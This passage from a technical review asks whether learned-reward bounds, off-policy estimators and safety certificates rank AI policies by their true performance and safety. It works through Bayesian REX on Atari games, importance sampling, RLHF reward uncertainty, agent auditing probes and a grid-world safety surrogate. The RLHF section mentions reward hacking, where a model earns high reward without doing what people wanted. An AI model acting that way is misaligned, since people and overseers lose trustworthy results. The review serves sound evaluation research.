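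Equally coherent evaluators can also rank policies differently. Merging lane features or splitting collision features changes the set of weights under consideration, so an evaluator with a different feature list may choose a different driver. Minimax on return and minimax on loss can also give different rankings, as in the earlier example with two plausible reward functions.

Song and Marrero note that a worst-case objective and an average-case objective can each favour a policy that performs far worse than the best one under some plausible model. They instead set a maximum loss, measured against the best policy under each model, and accept every option that stays within it. They tested this on treatment for high blood pressure, where future blood pressure and cholesterol are uncertain. Among about 32 million US adults with more than one admissible treatment, they could certify alternatives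 for 93.6% at a limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years (years of life weighted by health). When they ignored the uncertainty in the forecasts, their method met the limit for only 0.2%. Doctors and patients can choose among the certified treatments on other grounds instead of ranking them by their bounds.

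## Does a bound based on likely rewards restore the right order?

One remedy for an implausible worst case is to weight each reward function by how well it explains the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum's value-at-risk bound does this, and it ranked all three drivers correctly in the driving task. In later tests on video games, a similar bound identified some useless policies but ranked others far above the best player.

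### How the bound works

The method needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. Brown and Niekum assume that the demonstrator in state s picks action a with probability proportional to e^(cQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the return from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, under some candidate reward function. Good actions are therefore likely, but mistakes can happen. The more the evaluator trusts the demonstrator, the higher c is. At c = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, and as c grows the demonstrator approaches perfection. If Q is 0.1 higher for one of two actions, the demonstrator picks that action 73% of the time at c = 10 and 99.3% of the time at c = 50.

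Every reward function then has a likelihood, which is the probability that someone pursuing it would have acted as the demonstrator did. Multiplying this by a prior (Brown and Niekum use a uniform one) and rescaling gives the *posterior*, a probability distribution over reward functions given the demonstrations. The rest is a short procedure:

1. Draw reward functions from the posterior. The sampler takes small random steps through the possible weights and spends most of its time where the likelihood is high. In the grid worlds, Brown and Niekum ran it for 10,000 steps, dropped the first 100 and kept every 20th, because neighbouring steps are nearly identical. That left 495 reward functions.
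2. Compute the policy's loss under each one, which gives 495 losses.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Report one of the losses near the top of the list.

For the 95th percentile, the natural choice is the 471st loss, because 0.95 × 495 = 470.25. But a percentile estimated from 495 samples can easily be too low. Each sample has a 95% chance of falling below the true percentile, so the number that do so has a mean of 470.25 and a standard deviation of √(495 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 4.85. To be 95% confident of reaching the true percentile, Brown and Niekum go up by another 1.645 standard deviations, with a correction of one half because ranks are whole numbers:

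k = ⌈470.25 + 1.645 × 4.85 − 0.5⌉ = ⌈477.7⌉ = 478

The bound is therefore the 478th loss, and 17 of the sampled losses are larger. For the 99th percentile, the same formula gives the 494th loss, the second largest.

The extra seven places account only for the limited number of samples, not for a wrong value of c, a bad prior or a missing feature.

This bound also has slack, which now depends on how much a policy's evaluation varies across the likely reward functions. In a small navigation example, a single demonstration shows that red squares are worse than white ones, but not by how much. Brown and Niekum changed a policy one action at a time to lower its 99th-percentile bound, and the resulting policy avoided red squares more carefully than the original. This caution is sensible, but the same mechanism can penalise a good policy for doing something the demonstrations never covered.

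### Tight bounds in grid worlds

Brown and Niekum tested the bound in their 200 grid worlds with demonstrations from an optimal policy. The table gives the average gap between the bound and the true loss, next to the older guarantee from Syed and Schapire.

| Demonstrations | 95th-percentile bound | 99th-percentile bound | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.77 |
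| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.53 |

The 99th-percentile bound held in every trial, slightly more often than the 95th-percentile one. Syed and Schapire's bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to be as tight as the 95th-percentile bound is with one demonstration.

The test conditions favoured the algorithm, though. Brown and Niekum drew each world's true weights at random from the same set on which their prior is uniform, and the demonstrator was close to perfect, as they assumed by setting c = 100. When the prior and the model of the demonstrator are both right, the 95th percentile of the posterior exceeds the true loss 95% of the time on average, almost by definition. So the test mainly confirms that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold.

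The assumption about the demonstrator is easy to violate. In another test, the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. With c between 1 and 10, the bounds were still highly accurate and tighter than the feature-count bound. With c = 50, they often fell below the true loss. At that setting, even a mistake that loses little reward should be very rare, so the posterior puts more weight on reward functions under which the demonstrator's random actions were not mistakes. Earlier researchers had used values from 25 to 500 for expert demonstrations, so 50 was not unusual.

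Extra data may not help if the demonstrator model is wrong. Brown and colleagues ran the same kind of inference on demonstrations that were random wandering, with the trust setting at 50. The learned policy's average loss was 3.5 after two demonstrations and still 3.2 after thirty. They also tried a method that learns from rankings of the demonstrations instead of assuming they are nearly optimal. Its average loss fell from 1.8 to 0.006.

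### Bounds for Atari players

The ranking method is called Bayesian Reward Extrapolation, or Bayesian REX. Brown and colleagues designed it for tasks where the original procedure is too slow. The original has to find the best possible behaviour under every sampled reward function, which takes more than ten hours of training per sample for an Atari video game. Bayesian REX can draw 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

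The method starts from 12 recorded games ranked from worst to best, which give 66 pairwise comparisons. The recordings don't show the score. A neural network learns to compress the screen into 64 features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. A set of weights is likely if it gives the better game in each pair a higher return. If the better game's return is higher by 2, for example, that comparison has a probability of 88%.

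Brown and colleagues evaluate a policy by averaging its feature counts over 100 games and multiplying the averages by each sampled set of weights. They use the 5th percentile of the resulting returns as the lower bound, so higher is better. Then they compare the ranking of policies by this bound with the true game scores.

The main candidates were four players, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the real score. Brown and colleagues had noticed that better players also lasted longer, so they added a policy that does nothing. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, this policy scores zero but survives until the emulator times out after 99,994 steps. Its average return under the posterior was 102.5, well above the 57.6 of the best player, D. But its lower bound was −1557.1, compared with 31.5 for D and 7.9 for the weakest player, A. Ranking by the bound instead of the average therefore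 moved the do-nothing policy from first place to below A.

The bound also did well on four human demonstrations in Enduro, a racing game. It ranked good driving first (−113.2), then alternately passing cars and falling back (−130.4), then sitting behind the last car (−160.6), then ramming other cars (−214.3). All four runs were the same length, so the order can't be a side effect of survival time.

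In other games the bound failed badly. The table shows the initial bounds for selected policies and the bounds after a repair described below.

| Game | Policy | True score | Initial bound | Bound after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Player A | 338.6 | 10.8 | −0.5 |
| Seaquest | Player B | 827.2 | 24.1 | 2.0 |
| Seaquest | Player D | 887.6 | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| Seaquest | Do nothing | 0 | 842.5 | −578.2 |
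| Breakout | Player A | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Breakout | Player D | 41.2 | 6.2 | 17.1 |
| Breakout | Trained on the likeliest reward | 401.0 | −370.2 | 289.1 |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 0 | 1.0 | −13.5 |

In Seaquest, doing nothing had a bound more than 30 times that of the best player. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the best policy ranked last. Brown and colleagues suggest that this was because the best demonstration scored only 32 and never reached the top layers of bricks. The sampled reward functions therefore differed on whether hitting those layers was good. The slack problem recurs here because the best policy behaved least like the demonstrations and so had the most slack.

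### Long games and small errors

The return in these tests is the undiscounted sum of rewards over the whole game, so a tiny reward per step can add up to a large return in a long game. In Seaquest, the average predicted return was about 0.025 per step both for doing nothing and for player D. Doing nothing had a much higher total mainly because its game lasted 44 times as long.

Long episodes also magnify uncertainty about the reward per step. In Beam Rider, a bound of −1557 over 99,994 steps is about −0.016 per step. At least 5% of the sampled reward functions gave the idle screen an average reward that low or lower, which was enough to rank doing nothing last. In Seaquest, at least 95% of the sampled reward functions gave doing nothing a large positive return. Whether doing nothing ranked first or last therefore depended on the sign of a very small reward per step.

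The prior may have made this worse. Brown and colleagues exclude any reward function that gives the worst demonstration a negative return, and they describe this as shifting the range of returns. But shifting the reward at every step changes the return more in longer games. Adding 0.01 per step would add about 1,000 to the idle policy's return in Seaquest and about 23 to player D's.

Even the bound's successes may be due to game length. In Enduro, the bound correctly ordered all seven machine policies by score, from the one that does nothing to the best player. But sorting them by game length gives the same order, apart from one tie.

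Eight human demonstrations in Space Invaders show the problem more directly. Hiding behind a barrier without shooting scored zero but had a bound of 39.0. Shooting only the aliens in two columns scored 315 but had a bound of 25.9. Firing and deliberately missing also had a higher bound than shooting the two columns, at 29.9. Ranking the demonstrations by bound gave the same order as ranking them by length, except that one neighbouring pair was swapped.

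Brown and colleagues then compared only the first 600 steps, leaving out a run that had ended earlier. The three highest-scoring demonstrations now took the top three places, but with the second and third swapped. Hiding still ranked slightly above a demonstration that scored 80. The listed scores are for whole games, so some of these differences may be smaller over 600 steps.

Equal length doesn't always fix the order. In a Beam Rider test with 2,000 steps for every policy, a player trained on the true score earned 2,135 points and had a bound of 19.5, while a player trained on a reward from Bayesian REX earned 649 points but had a higher bound of 38.1. The second player had learned to maximise a reward from the same posterior that the bound uses, so it probably benefited from that posterior's errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, makes the general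 point that a reward model has to be reliable wherever optimisation leads, which fitting the existing data does not guarantee.

The ranking also depends on the learned features. With demonstrations from the same source but a different feature network, Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, ranked all seven Breakout policies correctly, including the idle one. But policies were misranked in other games. In Enduro, the best of six policies scored about 570 but had the lowest bound, below that of a player that scored 8. In Beam Rider, a policy that scored 879 had a bound of 61.2, while a player that scored 2,619 had a bound of 9.6. Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had overfitted to the rankings.

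### Repair by adding ranked games

Brown and colleagues fixed the two worst failures with very little extra data. For Breakout, they added one game from the best policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one idle game, ranked below them. After they sampled the posterior again, all six policies were in the right order. For Seaquest, they added one 3,000-step demonstration of doing nothing, ranked last, and the idle policy dropped to last place.

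This fix is useful and takes little effort, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The new rankings already label doing nothing as the worst policy, so placing it last is not much of a test. A stronger test would use a different useless policy that the new rankings don't include. The fix also had a small drawback in Seaquest, where player D fell below players B and C, although all three have similar scores.

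The fix also depends on someone suspecting the right failure. Brown and colleagues tried the idle policy because they had noticed the link between length and score. Whoever adds the ranking must also know which game is better, which is easy when the idle policy earns nothing but harder when two plausible policies differ in some rare harm.

### Ensembles and dropout

Brown and colleagues also tried two other ways to represent uncertainty about the reward. For the *ensemble*, they trained five networks from different starting points and treated the networks' disagreement as uncertainty. For *dropout*, they trained one network and made 50 predictions with it, randomly switching off parts of its last layer each time.

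Players A to D form six pairs in each of the five games, or 30 pairs in all. The table shows how many pairs each method ordered correctly by its lower bound, before any repair. It also shows the number of games in which doing nothing ranked below all four players. The last row gives the results of sorting the policies by game length, ignoring the reward.

| Method | Correct pairs of players (of 30) | Games with doing nothing below all four (of 5) |
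|---|---|---|
| Bayesian REX | 29 | 3 |
| Ensemble | 14 | 5 |
| Dropout | 30 | 2 |
| Game length alone | 28, plus one tie | 2 |

The ensemble was the best at detecting the idle policy but no better than chance at ordering the policies that played. In Breakout, it ranked those four policies in reverse order. With only five networks, the 5th percentile mostly reflects the lowest prediction, and the networks' predictions spread further apart as games got longer. In Space Invaders, the ensemble ranked the idle policy above the two highest-scoring policies, so the idle policy came last overall in only four games.

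Dropout ordered every pair of players correctly, but in Breakout and Seaquest it gave the best bound to doing nothing. Brown and colleagues note a theoretical weakness in dropout, which is that the spread it produces does not shrink towards zero as data accumulates, so it doesn't necessarily measure the evaluator's uncertainty.

Bayesian REX has the best balance of the three, but the last row shows that game length alone ranks ordinary players about as well. The stronger evidence for its ranking ability comes from the equal-length human demonstrations and from the idle policy in Beam Rider, where game length gives the wrong ranking.

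None of these tests measured harm. Game scores measure success, and a policy that does nothing in Breakout fails without hurting anyone. In Enduro, ramming other cars and staying behind them both score zero, so the scores can't be used to check the bound's ranking of ramming as worst, though most people would agree with it. The Atari results show whether a bound can recover a hidden objective. For safety, that objective would have to include the harm, and the ranked examples would have to reflect it.

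### Using the bound to decide when to stop

Later work has mostly used these bounds to check one policy against a limit. In *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024) let a robot ask for demonstrations until the value-at-risk bound on its loss falls below a threshold the user chooses. They divide the loss by the gap between the best policy and a random one, so 0 means optimal and 1 means no better than random.

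In simulated grid and driving tasks with a 95th-percentile bound, the robot almost always judged correctly whether it had reached the threshold. In the grid worlds, older guarantees would have needed at least 64,963 demonstrations even for the loosest threshold, 0.5. False declarations of success stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. In a study with 11 people, the robot stopped after seeing demonstrations in 22% of the states in a grid world and 25% in a driving task. Two simpler stopping rules needed demonstrations in 45% to 69% of states. The participants' ratings of the learned policies did not differ significantly.

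Dividing the loss by the gap between the best policy and a random one makes a threshold easier to understand, but it can change a ranking. Suppose this gap is 10 under one reward function and 2 under another. Policy A loses 2 under the first and nothing under the second, while policy B loses nothing under the first and 1 under the second. B has the smaller worst loss (1 against 2), but A has the smaller worst *normalised* loss (0.2 against 0.5).

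Trinh and colleagues' second stopping rule is closer to what is needed to rank policies. It compares the robot's policy with an existing baseline under each sampled reward function and puts a lower bound on the improvement. An evaluator could compare two candidates the same way and count how often one beats the other, which keeps the shared terms that are lost when each policy is bounded separately. But this can't correct a bad posterior. In Seaquest before the repair, doing nothing would almost certainly have beaten player D under the vast majority of sampled reward functions.

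The robot can also choose where to request a demonstration. Trinh and colleagues had it ask about the starting state with the highest value-at-risk, which cut the number of states it needed by about 13%. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out a flaw in this rule. A high loss from one starting state may come from a bad decision much later, and a demonstration at that later point would teach the robot more.

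Their alternative is to look for the demonstrations that reveal the most about the policy's loss at each decision. If every decision loses less than ε(1 − γ), the discounted total is below ε. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, each decision must lose less than 0.1. They prove bounds on the expected number of demonstrations needed to make the loss probably small, and describe this as the first such guarantee for noisy demonstrators in this setting. But the probability is still over the posterior. The method also assumes that the evaluator knows how noisy the demonstrator is, and that number caused the failure at c = 50.

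Two papers from 2026 work on the remaining assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* studies what several imperfect demonstrators can reveal together and gives conditions under which a finite number of them is enough. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* replaces sampling with a faster approximation of the posterior to handle larger problems. Neither result alone makes the order of two bounds reliable.

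### Learned rewards for language models

The same question arises on a larger scale with language models, because developers often train them on a reward learned from people's comparisons of answers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious version of such a reward, −β log E[e^(−r/β)], where r is the uncertain reward and β sets the degree of caution. If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², this equals μ − σ²/(2β).

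With β = 1, an answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 gets a cautious reward of 0. An answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 0.875, so it ranks higher. This ranking may be right, but only if the standard deviations are accurate. The paper lists calibration as a requirement for using its framework with a real reward model. It also cites evidence that pessimistic ensembles reduce *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high reward without doing what people wanted.

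Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, bound harmfulness directly. They train a cost model on people's judgements of which of two answers is more harmful. After training the language model, they score its answers to held-out prompts and compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost. If the bound is above a threshold, the method returns no model.

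With an allowed failure rate of 10%, 30 trials produced no failures. If the true rate were exactly 10%, 30 independent trials would all succeed about 4% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence that the rate was no higher. But the same cost model decided what counted as a failure, so the trials tested the sampling error and not whether the cost model identifies harm correctly. As a partial outside check, GPT-4 compared the harmlessness of answers to 100 new prompts. It rated the new method's answers better in 46% of cases and those of an earlier method without the guarantee better in 29%.

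The threshold is also a problem because the cost model learns only from differences between two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the training data equally well, but it could turn a pass into a fail at a threshold of zero. It would not change the ranking of two language models tested on the same prompts, although that ranking would still be wrong if the cost model missed the harms on which they differ.

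## Can bounds computed from another policy's data favour the worse policy?

Yes, they can. Evaluators who only have data from another policy usually reweight the recorded episodes, and the resulting estimates can favour the worse of two policies more than half the time. A confidence bound adds a penalty for behaving unlike the recorded policy, which can lower a good policy's ranking further. In most tests, though, choosing by tight lower bounds has still led to better policies than choosing by plain estimates.

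### Importance sampling

The standard reweighting method is *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to recorded episodes that the candidate policy would have been more likely to produce. With n recorded episodes, the estimate of the candidate's value is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ

where Gᵢ is the total reward in episode i. The weight wᵢ is a product with one factor per step: the probability that the candidate would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the recorded policy would take it. Suppose the recorded policy chose between left and right at random, and the candidate goes left 99% of the time. Each recorded left turn multiplies the weight by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, and each right turn multiplies it by 0.02.

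The estimate is unbiased as long as the recorded policy sometimes takes every action the candidate might take. Its average over many datasets is then the true value, but it can still rank two policies wrongly on most of them.

*Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) gives a one-step example with two actions, one with a reward of 0.1 and the other with a reward of 1. The recorded policy takes the poor action 90% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.19. The candidate always takes the good action, so its expected reward is 1. If the evaluator has only one record, there is a 90% chance that it contains the poor action. The candidate never takes that action, so its estimate is then 0, while the recorded policy's is 0.1. In the other 10% of cases, the candidate's estimate is 10. The candidate's estimate is therefore correct on average, but the worse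 policy has the higher estimate 90% of the time.

More records don't rule this out. If the recorded policy takes the good action once in 1,000 steps, 500 records will contain no example of it about 61% of the time.

The example is more worrying if the numbers measure harm instead of reward. The candidate then always takes the action that does ten times the damage, but 90% of the time its estimated harm is zero, so it ranks as safer. Importance sampling leaves out any outcome, good or bad, that is missing from the records.

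### Short episodes and short-sighted policies

Long episodes make the problem much worse because the weights are products. In another example from Doroudi and colleagues, an agent starts at random in a chain of 2 steps or a chain of 80. Action X earns 1 per step in the short chain and nothing in the long one, while action Y earns the reverse. Policy X takes action X 99% of the time, policy Y takes action Y 99% of the time, and the recorded policy picks between the two actions at random.

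| Policy | Value when run | Importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.39 | 0.98 | 1.98 |
| Y | 39.52 | 0.010 | 0.020 |

These are medians over 100 simulations. Policy Y is about 28 times better than policy X, but its estimate is about 100 times lower. A typical long record contains each action 40 times, which gives it a weight of about 10⁻⁵⁶ for either policy. The estimates therefore reflect only the short chain, where policy X is better. The *weighted* version divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Because half the records have almost no weight, this roughly doubles both estimates. Their order doesn't change.

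The table's caption gives 100 records per estimate and the text gives 1,000, but the difference hardly matters because only about one long record in 100 billion would have a weight above 1 for policy Y.

Real systems could have the same problem. A tutoring program that sets overly hard exercises may drive students away early, and importance sampling can favour it because its episodes are short.

Records of equal length don't guarantee a correct ranking either. Doroudi and colleagues describe a ten-state chain in which going left earns 1 and returns the agent to the start. Going right earns nothing until the last state, where it earns 10 per step. Over 200 steps, a policy that nearly always goes left earns about 198, and one that nearly always goes right earns roughly 1,700. With 1,000 random records, importance sampling ranked the left-going policy higher about 60% of the time. The weighted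 version did so about 95% of the time, even though evaluators often choose it for its lower variance.

### When is the comparison fair?

Doroudi and colleagues call a selection method *fair* if, whenever it chooses a policy, it is at least as likely to choose the best one as any other. For two policies whose returns can't be negative, they prove that importance sampling is fair if

w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ ≤ |V₁ − V₂| × √(2n / ln 2)

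Here w is the largest weight a policy can receive, M is its largest possible return and V is its true value. For example, if returns lie between 0 and 1, the two policies' largest weights are 1 and 20, and their true values differ by 0.3, about 1,700 records are enough. If episodes have ten steps and each policy's weight can grow by a factor of 1.98 at every step, the largest weight is 926 and the number rises to about 13 million.

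The evaluator doesn't know the true difference, so they supply the smallest difference that matters and the algorithm uses that instead. If the condition fails, the algorithm returns "No Fair Comparison" without choosing a policy. This is sensible, but Doroudi and colleagues expect it to happen often because the inequality behind the condition is loose. Fairness is also a weak standard, since a coin toss would meet it.

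Their more practical remedy, a *per-horizon* estimator, computes a separate weighted estimate for each episode length, then averages the results according to how common each length is. Long records are then compared only with other long records, so their tiny weights no longer matter. In the two-chain example, with 1,000 records and long chains of up to 80 steps, this estimator always chose the right policy.

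In that example, though, the policy doesn't affect episode length. If a bad tutor makes students leave early, the evaluator needs to know how long episodes would last under each candidate policy, which the records don't show directly. Doroudi and colleagues offer a heuristic for this and say it needs more work.

### How a confidence bound penalises unfamiliar policies

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 recorded drives, each scored 1 if it had no collision and 0 if it did. The familiar driver is the recorded policy, which avoids collisions in 60% of drives. The unfamiliar driver avoids them in 90%, but its weight is 20 on 5% of the records and zero on the rest.

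Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple lower bound by subtracting a margin of b√(ln(1/δ)/2n) from the estimate, where b is the largest possible weighted return and δ is the error rate. At 95% confidence, the margin is 0.04 for the familiar driver and 0.77 for the unfamiliar one. If both estimates are exactly right, the lower bounds are 0.56 and 0.13, so the driver that crashes four times as often ranks first. Correcting the order would take about 6,000 records.

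Unequal slack is again the problem. The unfamiliar driver has 20 times as much because only about 50 of the 1,000 records contain any information about that driver.

Better bounds reduce this penalty. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) describes a method from Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) that caps large weighted returns, and explains that a lower bound on the capped average is still valid because a cap can only lower the average. Capping helps when a few records have extreme weights. It doesn't help the unfamiliar driver, because a cap of 5 would reduce its average from 0.9 to 0.225. A cap is also unsafe for an upper bound on harm, since it would make the harm look smaller.

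The bound in *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) replaces the largest weight with a measure of how far the candidate's behaviour diverges from the recorded policy's. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) introduces a newer method, *logarithmic smoothing*, which counts a weighted reward of x as ln(1 + λx)/λ, where λ controls the amount of smoothing. With λ = 1/√1000, a weighted reward of 20 counts as about 15.5 and a weighted reward of 1 as about 0.98. The rest of the margin is the same for every policy.

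| Lower bound | Familiar driver (true value 0.6) | Unfamiliar driver (true value 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Divergence | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Logarithmic smoothing | 0.50 | 0.61 |

Only logarithmic smoothing ranks the safer driver first, although its bound for the familiar driver is looser than Hoeffding's. With real data, noise would typically shift the unfamiliar driver's smoothed estimate by about 0.1 in either direction. The preference for familiar policies also returns with larger weights. If the unfamiliar driver had a weight of 200 on one record in 200, its bound would fall to about 0.19 and it would rank second.

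### Evidence that lower bounds choose better

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, tested policy selection on one-step tasks built from classification datasets. In each task, a policy sees an example, picks a label and receives a reward of 1 if the label is right. The policy that produced the recorded data was systematically wrong on two labels. The candidates were one nearly ideal policy and two trained on the recorded data.

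Policies chosen using the paper's new lower bound, which is based on the weighted estimate, earned 0.90 or 0.91 on average on all eight real datasets. The *doubly robust* estimate predicts rewards with a fitted model and uses importance weights only to correct the model's errors. Policies chosen using that estimate, without a confidence margin, earned between 0.21 and 0.91.

Other lower bounds did less well. On synthetic data with 5,000 records, policies chosen using a looser bound averaged 0.71, compared with 0.90 for those chosen using the plain doubly robust estimate. That difference could easily be due to chance, since there were ten trials and the results varied widely. Another bound was usually too loose to select any policy. An approximate bound called empirical likelihood was very close to the true value on average, but it varied a lot between datasets, and the policies chosen with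 it on real data earned only 0.21 to 0.71.

Sakhi and colleagues ran a similar test on 11 datasets, repeating it ten times on each. They made the rewards noisy and added the faulty recorded policy to the candidates, so a selector could choose a policy worse than the one already in use. The table totals their results over all 110 runs. The gap column, from a separate test on the same datasets, gives the average distance between the bound and the true value as a share of the true value.

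| Selection method | Average gap | Chose the best policy | Chose one worse than the recorded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, no margin | – | 75 | 11 |
| Weighted importance sampling, no margin | – | 85 | 10 |
| Kuzborskij and colleagues' bound | 79% | 0 | 0 |
| Empirical Bernstein bound | 67% | 10 | 0 |
| Clipping bound | 39% | 35 | 0 |
| Implicit exploration bound | 37% | 80 | 0 |
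| Logarithmic smoothing bound | 30% | 86 | 0 |

The results are good evidence for using lower bounds to choose policies. Choosing by the plain estimates led to a policy worse than the recorded one in about a tenth of runs, while choosing by any of the bounds never did. Using the tightest bound also led to the best policy at least as often as using either plain estimate.

Tightness doesn't fully explain these results. The clipping and implicit exploration bounds have almost the same average gap, but the clipping bound identified the best policy 35 times and the implicit exploration bound 80 times. The clipping bound adds a separate penalty that grows with a policy's squared weights, while the implicit exploration bound adds the same margin to every policy. The bound that performed best in Kuzborskij and colleagues' tests never identified the best policy here. Its looseness may have done more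 harm because the rewards were noisier and there was a familiar fallback option.

Both studies use one-step choices and measure correct labels, so they don't test the long products of weights that caused trouble in the chain examples. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* includes a longer task, Mountain Car, in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill within 100 steps. The recorded policy acted at random. The selector used the cautious rule described earlier, subtracting C standard errors, with the random policy as the fallback.

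When most candidates were good, the best results came from C = 0, with no penalty. Selection by importance sampling improved much less than selection by the doubly robust estimate, mainly because it rejected policies that differed too much from random driving. When the candidates were instead trained to perform as badly as possible, smaller values of C made the choices less safe, and the doubly robust estimate was about as safe as importance sampling at the same C. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how good the candidates are, which the evaluator is trying to find out.

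### Ranking treatments for sepsis

In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Tang and Wiens ranked 96 policies for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used simulated patients so they could calculate each policy's true value. At each step a policy chose some combination of antibiotics, drugs to raise blood pressure and mechanical ventilation. Survival scored +1 and death −1.

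The main test used 10,000 recorded episodes in which treatments were chosen at random. With eight possible treatments, the chance that an episode matches a fixed policy for five steps is 1 in 32,768. A single mismatch would give the whole episode a weight of zero, so Tang and Wiens softened each policy by giving 1% of its probability to the other treatments.

Weighted importance sampling still ranked the policies fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would be a perfect order). The best method, *fitted Q evaluation*, reached 0.89. It trains a network to predict a policy's future reward from each state and treatment, which avoids long products of weights but takes much more computation. A method that combined the two had a correlation of only 0.64, and the policy it chose was sometimes worth over 0.5 less than the best one. If every patient either recovered or died, and the timing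 didn't affect the score, that difference would mean more than 25 extra deaths per 100 patients.

These estimates had no confidence margins, so the study doesn't show whether bounds would have prevented those choices. Random treatment also made the task easier than it would be in a hospital, because it covered every option. Selection was slightly worse when the records came from a nearly optimal policy that rarely experimented.

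### Auditing agents with logs and a few test runs

If the recorded policy never does something the candidate often does, more recordings of that policy can't supply the missing data. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) therefore add a small number of test runs, called probes. They look for situations that the candidate would often reach but the logs rarely cover, then design a separate policy to visit them. Their estimator weights each pair of situation and action by how often it would occur under the candidate relative to how often it occurs in the combined logs and probes, instead of multiplying factors over a whole episode.

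They tested this on a trained driving policy, using real traffic recorded by Waymo and replayed in a simulator. The score penalised leaving the road or overlapping another object, so it is closer to true harm than most scores in this literature. With 1,000 logged human drives, the typical error in the policy's estimated score was 0.038. Adding 50 ordinary runs of the policy reduced it to 0.023, and adding 50 probes reduced it to 0.011. More logs barely helped. In the tests with 100 probes, the error from the logs alone was 0.038 with either 1,000 or 2,000 drives.

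Probes weren't always better than running the policy. With 500 logged drives and 100 test runs, running the policy gave a slightly smaller error (0.016 against 0.017), but the difference was well within the uncertainty. Probes also have to visit the poorly covered situations, which is harmless in a simulator but could be dangerous on a road.

Li and colleagues measured how accurately they could score one policy but did not test whether they could rank several. An auditor who designs probes for only one of two candidates would learn more about that candidate and could give it a tighter bound. That candidate might then rank first because it was tested more, even if the other is safer.

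## Do formal safety certificates order policies by their real safety?

Formal safety certificates do not reliably order policies by their real safety. The usual certification methods are *sound*, meaning that any policy they certify meets the safety requirement within the model. But they are not *complete*, so they fail to certify some policies that meet it. A policy without a certificate may be dangerous, or it may be safe but the method was too crude to prove it.

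Song and Marrero distinguish infeasible problems from unresolved ones in their work on policies under uncertain models, where "safe" means that a policy's loss stays within a limit. They call a problem infeasible only if they can prove that no policy meets the limit, and unresolved if they can neither prove this nor certify a policy. Their better method certified a policy in 87 of 432 synthetic problems. They proved that 244 of the others were infeasible, which left 101 unresolved.

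A pass-or-fail certificate also does not rank the policies that pass. To rank them, an evaluator has to use the number the certificate is based on, which may not reflect how safe each policy is.

### A score that rises as safety is lost

Retraining a policy for a new task can make it unsafe on the old one. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) prevents this in small grid worlds. An engineer first labels as unsafe every action that could lead directly to an unsafe state, such as a hole in the ice. The policy gives each action a probability but always takes the most likely one. It is safe if that action is safe in every *critical state*, a state where at least one action is unsafe.

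This yes-or-no test provides no useful gradient for training, so training uses a *surrogate* instead, the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions, a total above M/(1 + M) guarantees that the most likely action is safe. With two safe actions, the threshold is 2/3. A total above 2/3 means that at least one safe action has a probability above 1/3, while the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3.

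Below the threshold, the surrogate can mislead. In their example, actions 1 and 2 are safe and action 3 is unsafe:

| Policy | Action 1 (safe) | Action 2 (safe) | Action 3 (unsafe) | Surrogate | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1, safe |
| B | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 3, unsafe |
| C | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1, safe |

The surrogate rises from A to B to C, but only B is unsafe. B puts more probability on safe actions than A does, but splits it more evenly among them, so the unsafe action is the most probable single action. In this example, we can tell whether a policy is safe only if the surrogate is above 2/3 or below 1/2, and all three policies fall in between.

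The surrogate would rank the policies correctly if they sampled their actions from their own action probabilities. Their chances of an unsafe action would then be 40%, 39% and 38%. The surrogate inverts the ranking because each policy always takes its most likely action instead.

A safe policy can also fall far short of the threshold. With one safe action at 0.25 and four unsafe ones at 0.1875 each, the policy takes the safe action, but its surrogate is half the required 0.5. Above the threshold, a higher score doesn't make a policy safer, since policies at 0.70 and 0.95 both take a safe action.

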